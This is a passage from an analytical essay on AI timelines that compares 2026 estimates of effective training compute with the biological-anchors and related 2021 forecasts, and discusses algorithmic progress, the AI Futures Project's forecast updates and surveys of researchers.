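| 10 | 5 × 10^31 | 2.5 × 10^33 |
| 50 | 1.6 × 10^35 | 4 × 10^37 |

If the last row were right, AI would already have passed Kokotajlo's budget. But Ho's guess is about recent progress, much of which came from reasoning models, so the average since 2020 should be lower. Gains of threefold a year until 2024 and tenfold a year since then would put the 2026 run at about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

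*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an even higher estimate. It measures how quickly newer models match older ones with less compute, and finds a gain of 16- to 60-fold a year. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, account for most of the estimated gain. Many people think their developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient software, which would make the models easier to match with less compute. The objection also affects the first column of the table. If Grok 4's software was less efficient than its rivals', its effective compute was lower than the formula gives.

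Errors in estimating physical compute matter less than errors in estimating software progress. When Epoch AI has to infer a model's training compute from its test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Changing the assumed software gain from threefold to fourfold per year changes the result after six years by a factor of 5.6.

### What the conversion assumes about 2020 techniques

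Saying that a model has 10^30 FLOP of effective compute means that a project using 2020 methods could have matched it with 10^30 FLOP, which nobody has tested. The formula also assumes that a software improvement reduces the compute needed by the same proportion at every scale, which is false for some of the most important improvements.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested this by training older and newer network designs with different amounts of compute. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the older LSTM at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The study accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.2-fold a year. It attributes close to 90% of that gain, measured in orders of magnitude, to improvements that save more compute at larger scales.

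Most of that gain came from the move to transformers and the Chinchilla study's better balance between model size and data. GPT-3 was already a transformer in 2020, so applying the 2012 to 2023 average to the years after 2020 counts part of a gain that researchers already had.

The Chinchilla correction came later, and it saves a larger share of compute at larger budgets. By the Chinchilla loss formula, a project that divides its compute optimally between model size and training data can match GPT-3's loss with about a third of GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and the loss of Kokotajlo's GPT-7 with about a twentieth of GPT-7's 6 × 10^34 FLOP. A project in the 2021 hypothetical would probably have made this discovery itself, since the experiments behind it needed only a tiny fraction of the compute such a project would have had.

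Extending such results very far is risky. The experiments on transformers and LSTMs used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, and Ho calls the extrapolation to 10^23 heroic. Kokotajlo's budget is twelve orders of magnitude above 10^23.

Better data causes a different problem. Ho thinks it may account for most of the software gain, because developers now filter their text heavily, generate some of it with other models and pay for specialised training tasks. But when a new model learns from an older one's output, some of the apparent software gain comes from compute used earlier. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of a larger language model, BERT, while using 3% of the compute, a figure that excludes the compute used to train BERT.

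Gains from training after pretraining are the hardest to convert into an equivalent amount of training compute. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the source of the threefold figure, does not cover them. But Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer on some tests. It also says that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on further training of a smaller model. A count of training FLOP also leaves out the extra compute that reasoning uses each time the model runs. For some tasks, there may be no equivalent amount of compute, if a larger GPT-3 could never have learned them from text alone.

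### Where 2026 falls on the 2021 estimates

A level of 10^30 FLOP is well above the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor, 10^28, but it is only a tenth of her short-horizon median and far below her medium-horizon median. Carlsmith gave a 25% chance of success at a lower level, 10^29. The distribution that Kokotajlo drew for a reluctant forecaster rises from 21% at 10^29 to 28% at 10^30.

AI has not yet met Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. It cannot do all the work of human scientists unaided, although it now solves famous mathematical problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. It also cannot do the tasks behind most of the world's jobs, many of which are physical. METR's longest time horizons are about a day, on tasks that are mostly software. Even in software, the effect on output is hard to measure. Epoch AI found that on about 2% of working days in the second quarter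 of 2025, contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged code that would have taken very high effort. A year later, the figure was 8%. Cotra's criterion was world economic growth ten times faster, and growth is not close to that.

This does not prove that 10^30 FLOP is too little. The system that sets off a transition can exist years before the economy changes, and historians might decide that the models of 2026 qualified. If we assume they did not qualify, we can remove the lower part of each distribution and rescale the rest. Carlsmith's probability that 10^35 FLOP is enough then falls from 65% to 53%, because 40 of the remaining 75 percentage points lie between 10^29 and 10^35. The reluctant forecaster's probability falls from 78% to 69%.

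But this update uses only the fact that no transformation has happened, and ignores how capable the models are. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates, with very large error bars, that ten times more effective compute raises a model's skill by about 1.2 standard deviations among the people in a profession. Five more orders of magnitude would then add about six standard deviations. In a profession of two million people, the best member is about five standard deviations above a typical one. On that estimate, a model that already works like a competent professional should not need another five orders of magnitude to transform research. The estimate comes partly from exams and programming contests, where models do unusually well, so it probably understates the remaining distance. It is still a good reason to lower the 2021 estimates less than the simple rescaling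 does.

### What went wrong in the biological anchors forecast

Scott Alexander's retrospective on Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the forecast's error to Cotra's projection of how fast effective compute would grow. Citing a comparison by John Crox, Alexander reports that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of compute. Their large error was expecting algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, when the actual gain was about 200%. They also made a smaller error by ignoring the growing length of training runs.

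Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image classifiers. Between 2012 and 2019, researchers cut the compute needed to match AlexNet, a famous early network, by a factor of 44. This halved the compute about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of roughly 70% a year. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because nobody could yet train such a system and improve its efficiency directly. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her model.

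Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but that it grew 10.7-fold. (He also gives 3.6 for the observed growth of physical compute, so one of the two figures may be a mistake.) *Takeoff speeds update* gives a bigger gap, with about 2.5-fold in Davidson's original model and 12-fold in Epoch AI's data. At a constant 3.6-fold a year, effective compute would take almost 22 years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude. At 10.7-fold it would take less than 12 years and reach that level in about 2032. When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's model, its date for artificial general intelligence moved from 2043 to 2030.

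Alexander thinks this largely vindicates the method, since correcting one or two inputs would have produced a very good forecast. He adds that Cotra should have been less certain. She gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast at the time he wrote. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had already pointed out that her model should have used distributions for the growth rates instead of single values.

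None of this tests Cotra's estimate of C, the compute requirement, because transformative AI has not arrived. Alexander says progress has already ruled out her anchor with a horizon of seconds, since models can do most tasks that take people seconds. But he confuses METR's time horizon with Cotra's horizon length, and a model trained on quick feedback might still learn to do long tasks. The largest training runs have also probably not reached the median compute requirement for that anchor.

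*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* rejects the vindication. It argues that a rough calculation with five inputs works well if each is off by about a factor of two, because the errors partly cancel and the result is usually off by less than a factor of five, but that the calculation is worthless if one input has nothing to do with the answer. The essay gives the nematodes in the evolution anchor as an example, and argues that we should doubt the other anchors too if the method could produce that one. On this view, the highest and lowest anchors cancelling out does not justify the method.

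The essay also disputes Alexander's claim that no paradigm change occurred. GPT-5 used at most about ten times more training compute than GPT-4, whereas earlier generations brought a hundredfold increase. Much of the improvement came from letting models think for longer, which changed the relation between training compute and ability that Cotra relied on. A commenter replied that long thinking soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can replace only a little of the growth in training compute.

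The objection to the anchors matters more for the fixed-budget question because it concerns C directly, while the change in how models use compute mostly affects the conversion to the 2020 scale. That change also fits Kokotajlo's sketches better than Cotra's model, since Amp(GPT-7) used about as much of its budget to run the model as to train it.

### The AI Futures model and its November 2026 update

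Kokotajlo now forecasts with the AI Futures Project, whose model still uses effective compute but drops the biological anchors and does not add up routes. The model estimates the compute requirement from trends in what AI can already do, whereas Cotra estimated the requirement first.

Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated when it would arrive in three ways, from METR's time horizons, from AI companies' revenue, and from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They gave uplift the most weight. In a simplified version, Kokotajlo put the uplift in August 2026 at 2 and the uplift needed at 20, with the excess over 1 doubling every five months:

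5 × log2((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

This gives a date of about May 2028. His starting value of 2 is very uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought the figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In April, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2 would more than double the wait, to almost four years.

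Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave basically the same answer, and he became somewhat more confident as a result. But he chose the inputs himself, and the methods all use the same projection of growth in effective compute. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* mentions the risk of unconscious bias in those choices. It also describes the idea that training compute is a single number that determines ability as "increasingly fraught".

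The remaining doubts in this approach concern bottlenecks rather than separate routes. Eli Lifland lengthened his forecast slightly because high-quality data might run short. Brendan Halstead thought the model overconfident and lowered its chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from almost 90% to 80%. If effective compute was 10^30 FLOP in 2026 and keeps growing about twelvefold a year, it will reach 10^35 in about 2031, when Halstead's forecast gives a roughly two-thirds chance of an Automated Coder. This is close to Carlsmith's 65%, although an Automated Coder is easier to achieve than APS-AI or TAI.

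The forecasts changed sharply in November, after METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng, METR found that a combined test score for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the evidence. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

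If that guess is right, AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this is five months ahead of AI 2027, the group's 2025 scenario. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company with such a system would do better relying on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Before the update, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast in the group, with a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

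Other forecasters reacted similarly. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and that Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics. The forecasts that moved most depend heavily on one company and on METR's guess about causes, so they are less secure than their agreement suggests.

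They are also weak evidence about C. Suppose a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives at the end of 2027 and counts as transformative. If software gains are threefold a year, another year of growth takes the largest run to about 3 × 10^31 FLOP, which is close to Cotra's short-horizon median and thousands of times smaller than Kokotajlo's budget. If the gains have been tenfold a year since 2020, the same run comes to about 10^35. Two forecasters who agree on the date could therefore disagree about whether Cotra's central estimate was far too high or almost exactly right.

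### Surveys on whether scaling will be enough

Large surveys of AI researchers give much later dates. Sarma and colleagues cite one, conducted in 2023 and published in 2025, in which the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey conducted the year before. The median for full automation of labour, which also requires companies to deploy the machines, was 2116. Rewording a question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. The 2023 responses also predate reasoning models and the results of 2026.

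A survey for the 2025 Presidential Panel of the AAAI, a scientific society for AI research, addressed the question about routes more directly. Of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield artificial general intelligence.

This is evidence of wide doubt about the language model route, but it does not contradict a high probability at 10^35 FLOP. The question gave no budget, and respondents may have been thinking of the next hundredfold increase in compute rather than the next billionfold one. "Current approaches" is also vague, since one person might include reinforcement learning on long tasks while another might mean only larger pretraining runs. A respondent who expected scaling to fail could still have thought that simulated evolution, or a new combination of known methods, would succeed with enough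 compute.

### Why the record does not settle the route estimates

Testing Carlsmith's 35% for multimodal scaling and his 40% for long tasks separately would require scaling up pretraining until it either succeeded or clearly failed, and only then turning to reinforcement learning. Companies had no reason to wait, so they added reinforcement learning while pretraining was still improving their models, and then built agents and program searches on top of the result. If these systems become transformative, that will support the combined 61% but will not show how to divide it between the routes.

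According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the news site Transformer, GPT-4.5 was one of the clearest tests of pretraining alone, and its disappointing reception strengthened doubts about scaling inside AI companies. But Epoch AI estimates that the model used about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, only three times as much as GPT-4. That is about half an order of magnitude on a scale that spans twelve, so GPT-4.5 is weak evidence about what pretraining would do with a million times more compute.

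The other routes have had no comparable test. No one has spent 10^26 FLOP on evolving minds from simple creatures (Crystal Nights) or on searching for the missing details of a simulated brain (Neuromorph). Their lack of results is therefore almost no evidence against them. The success of language models isn't evidence for them either, but it makes a test less likely, because a company with that much compute can expect a much safer return from its next language model.

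More compute will not fill this gap by itself, because each new generation of models also uses newer techniques. A direct test would train models with 2020 methods on much larger budgets and compare them with modern ones. Researchers could afford to run this test at 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, which would show whether the value of later discoveries keeps growing with scale. They would still have to extrapolate the result across ten orders of magnitude to reach Kokotajlo's budget.
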